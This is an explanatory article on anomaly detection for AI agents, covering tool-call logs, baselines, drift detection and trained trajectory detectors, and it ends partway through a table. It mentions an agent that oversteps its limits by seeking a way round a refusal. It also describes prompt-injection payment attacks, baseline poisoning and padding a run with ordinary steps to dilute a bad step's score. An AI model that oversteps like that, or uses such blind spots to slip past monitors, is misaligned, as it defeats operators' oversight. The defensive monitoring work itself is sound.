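# Behavioural anomaly detection for deployed AI agents, and how shared incident findings improve it

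## What counts as unusual behaviour in an AI agent

Behavioural anomaly detection means recording what a person, machine or program does and searching the record for departures from an expected pattern. Banks use it to find stolen credit cards, and security teams use it to find intruders on company networks. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the field, traces the field's statistics back to the nineteenth century. It defines anomalies as patterns that do not fit a well-defined notion of normal behaviour, and defining that notion is the hardest part for most systems.

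The method is now also applied to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions through software tools. Each action, such as running a command, reading a file or sending a message, is a tool call. A run is everything the agent does on one task from start to finish, and research papers usually call the record of a run a trajectory. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and holds these records. Companies that develop models are also operators when they run those models themselves, and the best-documented agent incidents of 2026 happened in developers' own evaluations and internal use, not in customers' deployments.

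### An invoice agent and its record

For example, an agent in the accounts office of a mid-sized company searches a shared mailbox for new invoices each morning, reads the attachments, drafts a payment for each invoice in the accounting system and sends the draft to a member of staff for approval. It has no authority to release money. One morning, it handles an invoice for $1,840 from the company's paper supplier.

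Several pieces of software contribute to the record of that run, and each contribution has its own gaps.

| Part of the record | In the invoice run | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The operator's standing instructions and the morning's task | What the agent had orders and permission to do | Instructions that arrived some other way, such as text inside an invoice |
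| Tool calls with their arguments | The search terms, the file name, the payee, account and amount, the approver | Which actions the agent requested, on what, in what order | Why it chose them |
| Results | The text of the invoice, the message "draft saved" | What information the agent had before its next step | Whether the invoice was genuine |
| Written reasoning | A note that the amount matches the purchase order | The stated reason for a step, sometimes before the agent takes it | Any reason the model did not write down |
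| Network log | Connections to the mail server and the accounting system | Traffic that no tool call accounts for | The purpose of the traffic and, with encryption, its content |
| Identity log | Sign-ins by the agent's account | Use of the account at odd hours or on systems outside the job | What the agent did after signing in |

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working out what to do next. The rest of the record is logs, which the surrounding software writes. In its reasoning, a model can give a reason that did not drive the action or leave out the one step that mattered. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead and then check it against the tool calls.

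*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for logging an agent's tool calls. It is a draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force and has no standing as a standard. Each entry records the agent's identifier, the machine it ran on, the time, a running number and a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break. The sample entry, for a payment, gives the tool's name, the payee, an amount of 2500 in US dollars, a duration of 142 milliseconds and the outcome, "allowed". An analyst could learn from it that the agent asked to pay and that the system let it, but not what document or instruction prompted the payment.

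The payee appears only as a scrambled identifier. Agent records can contain customers' names, payment recipients and the text of documents, so Sharif asks operators to store scrambled identifiers wherever they only need to match one entry with another. The identifier is enough to show that a payee is new, but somebody has to check the accounting system to find out who the payee is.

Company security teams already know how to read identity logs. Microsoft offers a monitoring service for agents that use its Entra sign-in system. The service flags an agent that opens resources it does not usually open, signs in far more often than usual, tries and fails to reach something it is not authorised to access, or signs in on behalf of a user whose own account is under suspicion. It examines the record after the actions have happened. The identity log would show if the invoice agent had opened personnel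 files, but it would look normal if the agent had drafted a payment to the wrong bank account.

A sign-in system also has less information about an agent than about a person. An employee logs in from a known device at some location, often with a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. Microsoft points out that an agent can gain access with none of these, so the service rates the agent's risk from its behaviour.

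### Known bad patterns and departures from normal

An operator can search these records in two ways. Rule-based detection looks for a known bad pattern, such as a payment to an account on a fraud list. Anomaly detection compares the record with a baseline, which is a statistical description of how the agent or a group of similar agents normally behaves. It often expresses the difference as a number called the anomaly score.

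The trade-off between fixed rules and anomaly detection is old and well understood. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a rule that looks for a malicious email attachment called "freepics.exe". If an attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the rule no longer matches. Simple rules also don't track earlier events, so they miss an attack made up of several steps that each look harmless alone. Anomaly detection can catch malware that nobody has catalogued, because the infected computer starts to send mail in bulk or use far more processing power than before.

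Anomaly detection can also produce false alarms. In another of the guide's examples, a maintenance job that moves large files once a month sets off an alert if the system's baseline covers only the weeks between runs. Such alerts are also hard to interpret, because an anomaly score may summarise hundreds of events, whereas a rule match shows what triggered it. *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* (2018), a French paper on user profiling, observes that people are understandably reluctant to take consequential action based on a black-box score. Most products therefore combine several methods, according to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*.

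The guide also describes a method in which someone writes down which actions are acceptable at each stage of a procedure, and the detector compares events with that description. In a file-transfer session, for example, most commands are suspicious before the user has logged in and ordinary afterwards. For the invoice agent, the description might require an approval between every draft and every payment. The method needs neither a list of attacks nor a history of normal use, so it catches a forbidden order of events on the first day of operation, but it cannot detect harm that consists entirely of permitted steps.

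### From users to programs and back to users

The general scheme dates from Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning proposed that a computer should keep audit records of what its users do, build a profile of each user's normal activity and treat marked departures from it as possible break-ins. Systems of this kind adjusted their profiles slowly as people's habits changed, and they flagged abrupt changes.

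In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied the idea to programs rather than people. They analysed system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. They reasoned that a program can do damage only through these calls, and that the calls follow a far more regular order than a person's activity over a working day.

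Their method first traces normal runs and records, for each system call, which calls follow it one, two or three places later. In the paper's worked example, the normal trace is *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close*. The detector then checks a new trace the same way and counts the pairs of calls that are missing from the record. Replacing the fourth call, *mmap*, with *open* produces four mismatches. A trace of length L, checked up to k places ahead, can have at most k(L − (k + 1)/2) mismatches. In the example, L is 8 and k is 3, so the maximum is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 and the altered trace scores 4 out of 18, or 22%.

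The method worked better on real software than its simplicity would suggest. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 specially written messages through sendmail, a standard Unix mail program, which made more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, about 1,500 entries described all of its behaviour in the test, and new patterns almost stopped appearing after about the first 3,000 calls. When the researchers ran known attacks against sendmail, 0.3% to 5.3% of the sequences were abnormal at their longest window, eleven calls.

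The same method would suit the invoice agent's tool calls. The notes would record that the agent drafts a payment after reading an invoice and requests approval after drafting the payment, so a run that went straight from reading an invoice to sending a message would produce a mismatch. The method would not flag a run that drafted the payment to the wrong account, because Forrest and colleagues recorded only the names of the calls, not their arguments. They also expected the method to miss an intruder who works through another user's account.

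Normal behaviour is also less stable in an agent than in a program such as sendmail, which makes anomalies harder to detect. Forrest and colleagues expected normal sequences to stay stable because most programs' code does not change and makes its calls at fixed places. An agent's model chooses each step as it goes, much as an employee would, so two runs on the same invoice can both be correct even if the agent looked up the purchase order first in only one of them.

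Meanwhile, work on employees continued with much larger records. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) described a system that profiled about 5,500 people at an unnamed company. Monitoring software on their computers captured roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, file accesses, emails, printing and web browsing. A separate team of experts then added invented misconduct, modelled on real cases, to the records of about 0.2% of users, affecting about 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day).

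The researchers found that insider misconduct consists of combinations of actions, each of which may be legitimate in another setting. Distinguishing misconduct from legitimate work often took information from outside the logs, such as organisation charts, project assignments and working hours. Their system started from single suspicious indicators, statistical anomalies, and scenarios built from documented cases. At its best, its list of the fifty most suspicious user-days contained 65 times as many user-days involving misconduct as a random list would. That is a strong result, but misconduct was so rare that this meant only two or three of the fifty. The team did not consider the system ready for deployment.

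Commercial products developed the same way. The research firm Gartner published a market guide to "user behavior analytics" in 2014. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, Gartner coined the term "user and entity behavior analytics" in 2015 for products that also profile servers, routers and connected devices. Sharif presents the 2026 draft as the equivalent for agents. He argues that agents need their own version because they generate events at ten to a thousand times the rate of human users, hold cryptographic keys instead of passwords, and face attacks with no human counterpart.

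### Three kinds of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues sorted anomalies by how much of the record a detector needs to recognise them. A point anomaly is a single item that is odd compared with the rest. If the invoice agent has never drafted a payment above $12,000 and then drafts one for $90,000, that tool call is a point anomaly, and a detector can find it from the amount alone.

A contextual anomaly is unusual only because of its circumstances. In the survey's example, a shopper usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 at Christmas, so spending $1,000 in a week in July is an anomaly. The invoice agent might draft a $9,500 payment for the office rent on the first of every month. If it drafts a second one on the seventeenth, the payee and amount are ordinary and only the date is unusual. The detector can use a circumstance only if it is in the record, which always includes dates but not a phone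 call in which the landlord asked for an early payment.

A collective anomaly is a group of items that is unusual even though each item looks normal on its own. Suppose payment drafts above $5,000 need a second approver, and one afternoon the agent drafts nine payments of $4,900 to the same supplier. Each would pass on its own, so a detector that scores tool calls one at a time cannot flag the pattern. Chandola and colleagues note that most research had focused on point anomalies, and their survey leaves out techniques for collective anomalies because they differ so much from the rest. This gap matters for monitoring agents because a run is a sequence of steps, and much of what can go wrong depends on how those steps combine.

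### Unusual runs and harmful runs

All of these definitions concern rarity. An operator cares about harm, and the two overlap only in part.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks normal** | The agent drafts the paper supplier's monthly payment at the usual amount. | The paper supplier bills the usual amount for a delivery that never came, and the agent drafts the payment. |
| **Looks unusual** | The yearly insurance premium falls due, and the agent drafts $38,000 to a payee it has not paid for eleven months. | Late one evening the agent drafts six payments of $9,000 to a payee it has never paid before. |

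Anomaly detection cannot catch the false delivery, because every tool call, argument and sign-in in that run falls within the normal range. The evidence of fraud is an empty shelf in the warehouse. Sharif concedes that the proposed framework cannot detect an agent that does harm while always staying within its baseline. An operator needs some other check here, such as matching invoices against delivery notes.

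Harmless behaviour can look as unusual as an attack. In their 1996 experiments, Forrest and colleagues set up a harmless fault in which two mail accounts forwarded messages to each other in a circle. At the longest window, 2.3% of the resulting system-call sequences were abnormal, compared with 2.2% for a successful attack on the printing program lpr and 0.3% for one of the attacks on sendmail. Any threshold low enough to catch both attacks would also have flagged the forwarding loop.

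Microsoft's service handles this through the options it gives an administrator who has investigated an alert. By choosing "Confirm safe", the administrator marks the alert as a mistake and tells the system to stop flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" covers, among other things, the "benign true positive", where the behaviour was unusual but harmless and the administrator wants to be alerted next time. The insurance premium belongs in this category, because an accounts office would probably still want a person to look at a $38,000 draft each year.

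### What may lie behind an alert

An alert does not come with a cause attached, and at least four quite different causes can produce one.

The most mundane kind of unusual behaviour is error, such as misreading a decimal point or using last year's supplier list. Errors can also build up slowly. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, customer guidance from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, mentions agents that drift towards less capable tools or pass a gradually rising share of cases to humans. AWS warns that measures of speed and error rate alone will miss such changes, and advises operators to track what the agent does as well.

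Planted instructions, usually called prompt injection, are a form of hijacking. Someone hides text in a document that the agent will read, and the agent acts on it as though its operator had written it. Sharif gives an invented example. A shopping agent normally makes payments of around $40, 95% of them through one payment service, and produces about eight events a minute. After an injection, it attempts $5,000 payments to an unknown recipient through a different service, fifteen times in thirty seconds. The payment route, recipient and pace all depart from the baseline, which triggers the alarm. This attack is easy to detect. If the agent instead made a single $45 payment through the usual service, the only clue would be the new recipient, and new recipients are common in shopping.

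When an outsider steals an agent's key or access token and acts under its name, the agent itself may have done nothing. A good way to recognise the theft is to compare the identity log with the agent's own record, because the log will show activity that has no matching prompt or reasoning in that record. The operator has to cancel the stolen credential, since changing the agent's instructions will not help.

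The remaining cause is a model that oversteps its limits to finish a task, without any attack. For example, the invoice agent cannot open a supplier's file and looks for another way to open it instead of reporting the problem. Existing monitoring guidance barely covers this. Sharif lists thirteen threats and attributes misbehaviour by a legitimate agent to injection, tampered data or software, or hostile direction from outside. The nearest entry to unprompted overstepping is an agent that creates a second agent to do what its own rules forbid. Microsoft likewise treats a failed access attempt as a possible sign of an attacker with a stolen token. The same signals would still appear, since an agent looking for a way round a refusal also makes failed attempts and visits unfamiliar resources, but an analyst who expects an intruder may find none and close the case.

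### How to measure a detector

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of bad runs that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, and it can be low even when the false positive rate is small, because harmless runs far outnumber bad ones.

"Bad" in these definitions means harmful or forbidden, so the insurance premium counts as a false positive however unusual it was. An operator can calculate recall only over known bad runs, so the payment for the missing delivery isn't counted until someone checks the warehouse. Adjusting a detector to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. According to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alarms, which take up analysts' time.

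## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

To build a baseline, an operator chooses what to measure, collects records of normal runs, fits a statistical model to them, scores new runs against the model, and updates the model as the agent's work changes.

### Choosing what to measure

Statisticians call the measured quantities features. The obvious ones for an agent are which tools it calls, how often, in what order, how much data it handles and where the data goes. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

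| Feature | Normal for the invoice agent | A departure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mailbox search, attachment reader, payment drafts, approval requests | A call to the tool that edits supplier records |
| Frequency | 20 to 35 payment drafts each morning | 140 drafts in one morning |
| Order | The agent reads an invoice before each draft | A draft with no invoice before it |
| Amount of data | 5 to 15 megabytes of attachments a day | 2 gigabytes |
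| Destinations | The mail server and the accounting system | A file-sharing website |

The features worth tracking differ between agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests counting outgoing emails and look-ups across different customers' records for a customer-support agent, and commands and code changes for a coding agent. AWS warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections.

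Sharif adds the cost of each task and the concentration of payments among recipients. One measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each recipient's share. If the invoice agent divides its payments equally among four suppliers, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one supplier receives 70% and the other three 10% each, it rises to 0.52. A jump like that can reveal that one account is receiving a larger share of the money, even when every payment is a normal size.

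All of these features come from names, times, sizes and amounts, which take little space to store and reveal less than the text of documents. But they can miss most signs of an attack. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on 4,402 recorded runs. In 3,797 of them, an attacker had altered a tool's input, its output, or both. Zavrak measured each detector by the chance that it ranks a random attacked run above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A detector that used tool names, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.64. The same kind of detector scored 0.917 when it used the text of the arguments and responses, because these attacks mostly left the choice of tools unchanged.

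Even with the text, the detector caught only 37% of the attacks that altered only a tool's input. Swapping one file path for another barely changes the text, and changing the bank account number on a familiar supplier's invoice would be similar. For the invoice agent, a better feature would be whether the account number matches the one on file.

Zavrak's detectors learned from labelled attacks, which an operator working only from normal runs does not have. The experiment therefore shows which features carry information, but an ordinary baseline built on them might do worse. All the attacked runs also came from one model, while the harmless runs came from eight, so the text-based detector may have partly learned that model's writing style.

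### Collecting normal runs

Cloud providers give fairly similar advice on how much history to collect. AWS tells operators to collect two to four weeks of measurements for each agent, including how often it picks each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it goes through and how often it hands a case to a human. Boomi, which sells software for connecting business systems, describes a normal range calculated from the last 30 days in its documentation page *Detecting anomalies*. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service in which light statistical models first pick out unusual sessions, so that a slower, more expensive analysis examines only those.

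Two to four weeks of history will usually miss rare but expected events, such as paying the yearly insurance premium, so the operator can keep a separate list of them.

The operator should also test the baseline on tasks it left out of the history. When Zavrak split the runs at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the score of the detector without text rose from 0.64 to 0.898 because it had learned which tools went with which tasks. An operator that tests a baseline on familiar jobs will get a similarly inflated score, and then a burst of false alarms when the agent receives a new kind of job.

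### One agent or a group of agents

A baseline can describe a single agent or a group of agents that do similar work. Boomi's service evaluates each running copy of an agent separately, so anomalies in one deployment do not affect the baseline of another. Sharif's draft compares each agent with both its own past behaviour and a peer group. A recognised authority signs each peer group's membership list, because an agent could otherwise claim to belong to a group with a looser baseline.

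Suppose a company runs twelve invoice agents, one for each subsidiary. If one starts drafting twice as many payments while the other eleven stay the same, the cause probably lies with that agent or its subsidiary. If all twelve double their drafts on the same morning, each differs from its own history but matches the group, and the analyst should look for a shared cause, such as a new model version or the end of the financial year.

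Group baselines can also hide real differences. A subsidiary that mostly pays foreign suppliers will look anomalous every day compared with the others, unless the baseline also accounts for its own history.

### Fitting a model and scoring runs

One of the simplest models is a table of transition probabilities. For each tool call, the operator counts what the agent did next during the collection period and turns the counts into probabilities. If the agent read an invoice 1,000 times and drafted a payment immediately afterwards 800 times, the probability of that step is 0.8.

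A new run's score is the average of −ln p over its steps, where p is the probability of each step and ln is the natural logarithm. A step the agent always takes scores 0, and rarer steps score higher. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Run | Step | p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Search mailbox, then read invoice | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| | Read invoice, then draft payment | 0.8 | 0.22 |
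| | Draft payment, then request approval | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| | **Average** | | **0.13** |
| Odd | Search mailbox, then read invoice | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| | Read invoice, then export supplier list | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| | Export supplier list, then email an outside address | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| | **Average** | | **3.64** |

The odd run scores almost thirty times as high as the normal one, but only because it is short. Suppose the agent takes the same two odd steps in a 200-step run while working through a backlog, and the other 198 steps average 0.127. The total is 198 × 0.127 + 10.82, or about 36, so the average is 0.18. This is close to the normal 0.13, and any threshold low enough to flag this run would also flag many harmless ones. Anyone who wanted to hide a bad step could therefore pad the run with ordinary steps.

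One remedy is a sliding window. The detector averages every stretch of, say, five consecutive steps and keeps the highest average. If the two odd steps are next to each other, the highest average is 2.24 however long the run is. If they are fifty steps apart, no window contains both, and the highest average drops to 1.34.

Alternatively, the detector can score a run by its most unusual step, which here gives 6.21 wherever the odd steps fall. However, long runs have more chances to include a harmless oddity. If an agent has a 0.2% chance at each step of doing something equally unusual but harmless, 33% of its 200-step runs will contain at least one such step, compared with 0.6% of its three-step runs. The operator therefore has to compare long runs with other long runs.

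Real agents are also less predictable than the invoice agent in this example. In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) analysed 347 runs of a general-purpose agent over eight days and classified each step as exploring (gathering information), executing (changing something), planning, or verifying (checking a result). The table gives the measured probability that each type of step followed another.

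| From | To exploring | To executing | To planning | To verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 57.2% | 23.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Executing | 20.1% | 68.0% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Planning | 56.8% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| Verifying | 39.1% | 19.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% |

With these probabilities, an ordinary step scores about 0.96 on average, compared with 0.13 in the illustrative run, so unusual steps stand out less.

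The table also shows that some transitions are too rare to estimate reliably from this data. The agent never planned twice in a row, so that transition has an estimated probability of zero, and its score, −ln p, would be infinite the first time it happened. The usual fix is to add a small number, often one, to every count before calculating the probabilities. The 0.2% for verifying straight after exploring is based on about three instances, so two more would nearly double it.

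Measuring longer patterns takes far more runs. Four types of step can form 16 pairs, but 256 sequences of four. Deng estimates that a single user who gives the agent about ten tasks a day would need roughly a year to measure the four-step sequences reliably. Tracking twenty tools individually instead of grouping them would produce 400 pairs to measure. Neural sequence models can capture longer patterns, but they also need many runs.

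### Catching slow change

An agent's behaviour can also change so gradually that no single run or day looks odd. Suppose the invoice agent opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the operator sets an alert at 55. If the average slowly rises to 45, the agent will seldom trigger the alert, even though it opens an eighth more files than before.

A method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, handles this by keeping a running total of small deviations:

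S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the day's measurement, μ is the baseline average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so quiet days do not offset later busy ones. The detector raises an alert when S exceeds a limit h. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects slow decreases.

Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and five standard deviations for h, which here means 2.5 and 25. On a day with 40 files, the total falls by 2.5, but never below zero. If the agent opens 45 files every day, the total rises by 2.5 a day and passes 25 on the eleventh day. A larger h means fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

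CUSUM can miss a change if the baseline is updated too often. If the operator recalculates μ from the latest week, μ becomes 45 after seven days, when the total has reached only 17.5. The total then falls and never triggers an alert. Sharif's draft avoids this by requiring two baselines, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days. Every new event is scored against both, and a wide gap between the two baselines is itself a reason for an alert. A CUSUM should take its average from the 90-day baseline.

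### Agents with no history

On its first day, an agent has no established normal behaviour to compare its actions with. Engineers call this a cold start. Google Cloud's service cannot enrol an agent until the agent has produced records.

One of Microsoft's sign-in checks for people has a learning period that ends after 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. The same rule would suit agents badly, because an agent that signs in every five minutes would reach 10 logins within an hour, before it had done most of its job even once. An agent's learning period has to cover the different kinds of work it does, including month-end work, and not just a set number of events.

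While a new agent has little history, the operator can borrow a baseline from similar agents and give the new agent's own record more weight as it grows. A simple formula is p = (c + m × g)/(n + m), where g is the group's probability of taking a step, n is the number of times the new agent could have taken it, c is the number of times it did, and m sets the weight of the group's behaviour. Suppose that after reading an invoice, agents in the group draft a payment 80% of the time, and the new agent has done so in 12 of 20 cases. With m at 100, the estimate is (12 + 80)/120, or 77%. If the agent's rate is still 60% after 900 cases, the estimate falls to 62%. Another operator might also already have a history for the agent, and Sharif's draft lets operators exchange signed baselines for this purpose.

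If there are no similar agents, the operator can run the new one on sample tasks before giving it real work. During the first weeks, the operator can also rely on a written description of permitted steps, which needs no history.

### Updates that change what is normal

A new model version or a reworded prompt can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. Deng compared Llama models of three sizes on coding tasks and found that the largest spent 26.1% of its steps on verification, compared with 17.0% for each of the two smaller ones. The largest model contributed only 40 runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, a company that switched to it from a smaller one would probably see many false alerts caused by the extra checking.

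A smaller change can affect a baseline as much. On the fifth of the eight days, Deng switched on a program that inserted warnings into the agent's prompt when the agent seemed to be repeating itself. Average use fell from 275,000 tokens (short pieces of words) per run to 154,000. Other things may have changed at the same time, but a baseline of tokens per run from the first four days would have been out of date on the fifth.

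AWS advises operators to show anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard, so that an analyst can see whether a shift began with an update. Sharif's draft goes further and requires a signed log entry for every change of code, model or supporting software. A sudden shift in behaviour without such an entry triggers an alert. A logged update may still contain a fault that makes the agent's behaviour harmful, so a cautious operator runs the new version on a fixed set of old tasks before release and examines the differences.

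The work can also change while the agent stays the same. AWS distinguishes a change in the inputs, a change in the right response to them, and a decline in the quality of the output. For the invoice agent, these could be a supplier starting to send scanned paper invoices, a new company rule on approvals, and more misread amounts. Only the last requires repairing the agent, although all three may affect the anomaly score in similar ways.

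AWS recommends updating the baseline weekly on a rolling basis for agents under active development, and monthly or less often for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as anomalous. But an operator that changes its agent every week and discards the old baseline with each change will never collect the two to four weeks of history that AWS also recommends. The operator can instead keep the baseline for features that an update should not affect, such as payees and network destinations, and relearn it only for features that depend on how the model behaves, such as the order of steps.

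### Harmful behaviour in the history

A baseline describes what the agent did during the collection period, whether or not it should have. If the agent exported the supplier list straight after 5% of the invoices in the history, that step's score would fall from 6.21 to 3.00. If the agent did this every day, the step would look routine.

In a mild case from Deng's data, the agent checked its work after only 2.1% of its executing steps, which Deng considers the agent's most serious structural weakness. A detector built on this table would treat the lack of checking as normal and give verifying after executing a high anomaly score of 3.86. All 20 runs that contained this step succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all runs, but at that overall rate 20 runs would all succeed by chance about one time in five.

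An attacker who controls an agent can also contaminate its baseline deliberately, by increasing its access a little each week until the final theft resembles the agent's recent behaviour. Sharif calls this baseline poisoning, and the 90-day baseline is partly a defence against it. Comparing the agent with a peer group gives a second reference that an attacker cannot shift through one agent. This helps less when the unwanted behaviour comes from a model or prompt that the whole group shares, because then every agent in the group shows it.

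The most direct remedy is to inspect the history before learning from it. The operator can search the runs for known bad patterns, have people read a sample, and leave out the runs that fail. It can also remove the most unusual runs automatically, but this would discard rare but legitimate activity such as the insurance premium. During later updates, flagged runs should stay out of the baseline until somebody has reviewed them, because otherwise an attack that nobody investigated would be learned as normal behaviour.

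### What security teams report

On 5 November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of security professionals about this kind of monitoring. Geller (2026) reports in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* that 46% of respondents said they could not establish safe baselines for agents' activity. Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in this result, since its *News & Press* page advertises a product that detects risky behaviour by agents in cloud systems.

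Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reported that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at maintaining such baselines. These ratings are people's opinions of their own employers, and the survey did not test any detector. Only about half of the organisations kept baselines for agents at all, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins, so some of the 46% may never have tried to build one. Investment may change that, since 43% said they would spend more on agents than on any other area of behavioural monitoring over the next two years.

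Some agents don't exist long enough to build up a history of their own. The security chief of a software company told the survey's researchers about AI activity that lasted just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic from such activity but be unable to tell which agent produced it, particularly if another process created the agent for a single job. The operator can instead keep a baseline for each type of job, provided that the log records which job each agent was doing.

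## Models trained to recognise faulty action sequences

A baseline needs a history, either the agent's own or that of similar agents. Researchers have also trained detectors that work on agents with no history, using thousands of runs by unrelated agents. These detectors have to learn what sound runs by different agents have in common, such as steps that suit the task and follow a sensible order.

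### Why an average hides one bad step

These detectors usually start by turning each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, such as "draft payment" in one company's software and "prepare transfer" in another's. In a table of transition probabilities, they would be unrelated entries.

Standard anomaly detectors take one list of numbers per run, and the simplest way to produce it is to average the embeddings of all the steps. As with average anomaly scores, a bad step then has less effect in a longer run. In a 200-step run, replacing a good step with a bad one moves the average by only 1/200 of the distance between their embeddings. Two harmless runs could easily differ by more than that because they concern different suppliers. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so a run that drafts a payment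 and then reads the invoice has the same average as one that reads the invoice first.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested three standard detectors on such averages and reported their F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best scored 0.69, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.57. The test set held 1,000 good runs and 836 faulty ones, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.63. The other two detectors scored lower than that, at 0.55 and 0.53.

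A recurrent neural network avoids the averaging by processing the steps one at a time and updating a running summary after each one. Each update depends on the summary so far, so the same steps in a different order produce a different result.

### Trajectory Guard

Advani's own detector, Trajectory Guard, takes embeddings of the task description and the sequence of steps. One branch compresses the task into 128 numbers, v_t. In the other, a recurrent encoder compresses the whole sequence of steps into another 128 numbers, v_s. A recurrent decoder then tries to rebuild the original sequence from v_s alone, so the encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder.

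Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = L_contrastive + α · L_reconstruction

Advani set α to 0.5. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the original step embeddings and the rebuilt ones, and is used to check whether the sequence is well formed. Because 128 numbers cannot hold every detail of every possible sequence, the model learns mainly the patterns that recur in good runs. It rebuilds a run with steps in a strange order inaccurately, and the large error marks the run as suspicious.

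A well-formed sequence can still be the wrong one. If the task is to pay the paper supplier and the agent neatly updates another supplier's address, the decoder may rebuild the run without trouble. The contrastive loss covers this case by pulling each task close to its own run and pushing it away from the runs of other tasks. In its standard form, it is

max(0, d(v_t, v_s) − d(v_t, v_o) + 1)

where d is the distance between two lists of numbers and v_o is the run of some other task. If the right run is 0.4 away from the task and the other run is 0.9 away, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once the other run is at least 1.4 away. In a validation test, the contrastive loss alone gave an F1 of 0.82 and the reconstruction loss alone 0.75, while the two together gave 0.92.

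Advani trained the network on 5,752 good runs, some written as plain-language commands for banking, telecoms and similar businesses and some as structured tool calls. To make faulty runs, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good ones. In one example, an agent has to check a customer's roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a business line. The altered version swaps two of these steps and adds a search for new apps and a check for maintenance on phone towers. Advani also used altered runs to choose the alert threshold, so the detector did not depend on good runs alone.

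Trajectory Guard scored an F1 of 0.88 on the plain-language runs and 0.94 on the structured ones, in test sets with roughly equal numbers of good and faulty runs. By those figures, it flagged about 5% of the good runs as faulty. Faulty runs are rare in deployment, so most of its alarms there could be false.

Advani then tested Trajectory Guard on two outside datasets: 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents from Who&When. Recall was 0.86 on RAS-Eval and 0.92 on Who&When. Neither dataset contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would score 1.00 on both. The results therefore do not measure how many false alarms Trajectory Guard would raise on these systems.

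The detector's clearest advantage is speed, which is useful for live blocking because the agent has to wait for each check before it can act. It checks a run in 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, whereas the language models in the comparison took 557 to 892. One of those models, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate than the detector on the altered runs, with an F1 of 0.95.

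The model does worse on long runs, with an F1 score of 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. Precision fell because the model compresses each run into 128 numbers, which are too few to rebuild a long but valid sequence. A deployed agent might take far more steps than that, for example hundreds to work through a backlog of invoices.

### TrajAD and the first bad step

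Trajectory Guard classifies each run as a whole. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that also identifies the step where the run first went wrong. This required faulty runs with the bad step marked, so they created more than 30,000 synthetic ones in a dataset called TrajBench.

Their method takes a correct run and alters one step, usually near the middle. A language model then writes the rest of the run as though the agent had continued from there. If the invoice agent drafts a payment for $18,400 instead of $1,840, the continuation would also request approval for $18,400. The error spreads through the later steps, as it often does in practice, and the researchers know exactly where it began.

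| Type of fault | How the researchers plant it | What it could look like in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Replace a piece of reasoning with a flawed one, or change the tool or its arguments | The agent misreads the amount and drafts a payment for $18,400 |
| Process inefficiency | Insert a loop or a detour that leaves the outcome unchanged | The agent opens the same invoice three times before it drafts the payment |
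| Unwarranted continuation | Remove a tool that the task needs, or report the task as finished, and let the run go on | The accounting system shows the invoice as paid, and the agent drafts a second payment |

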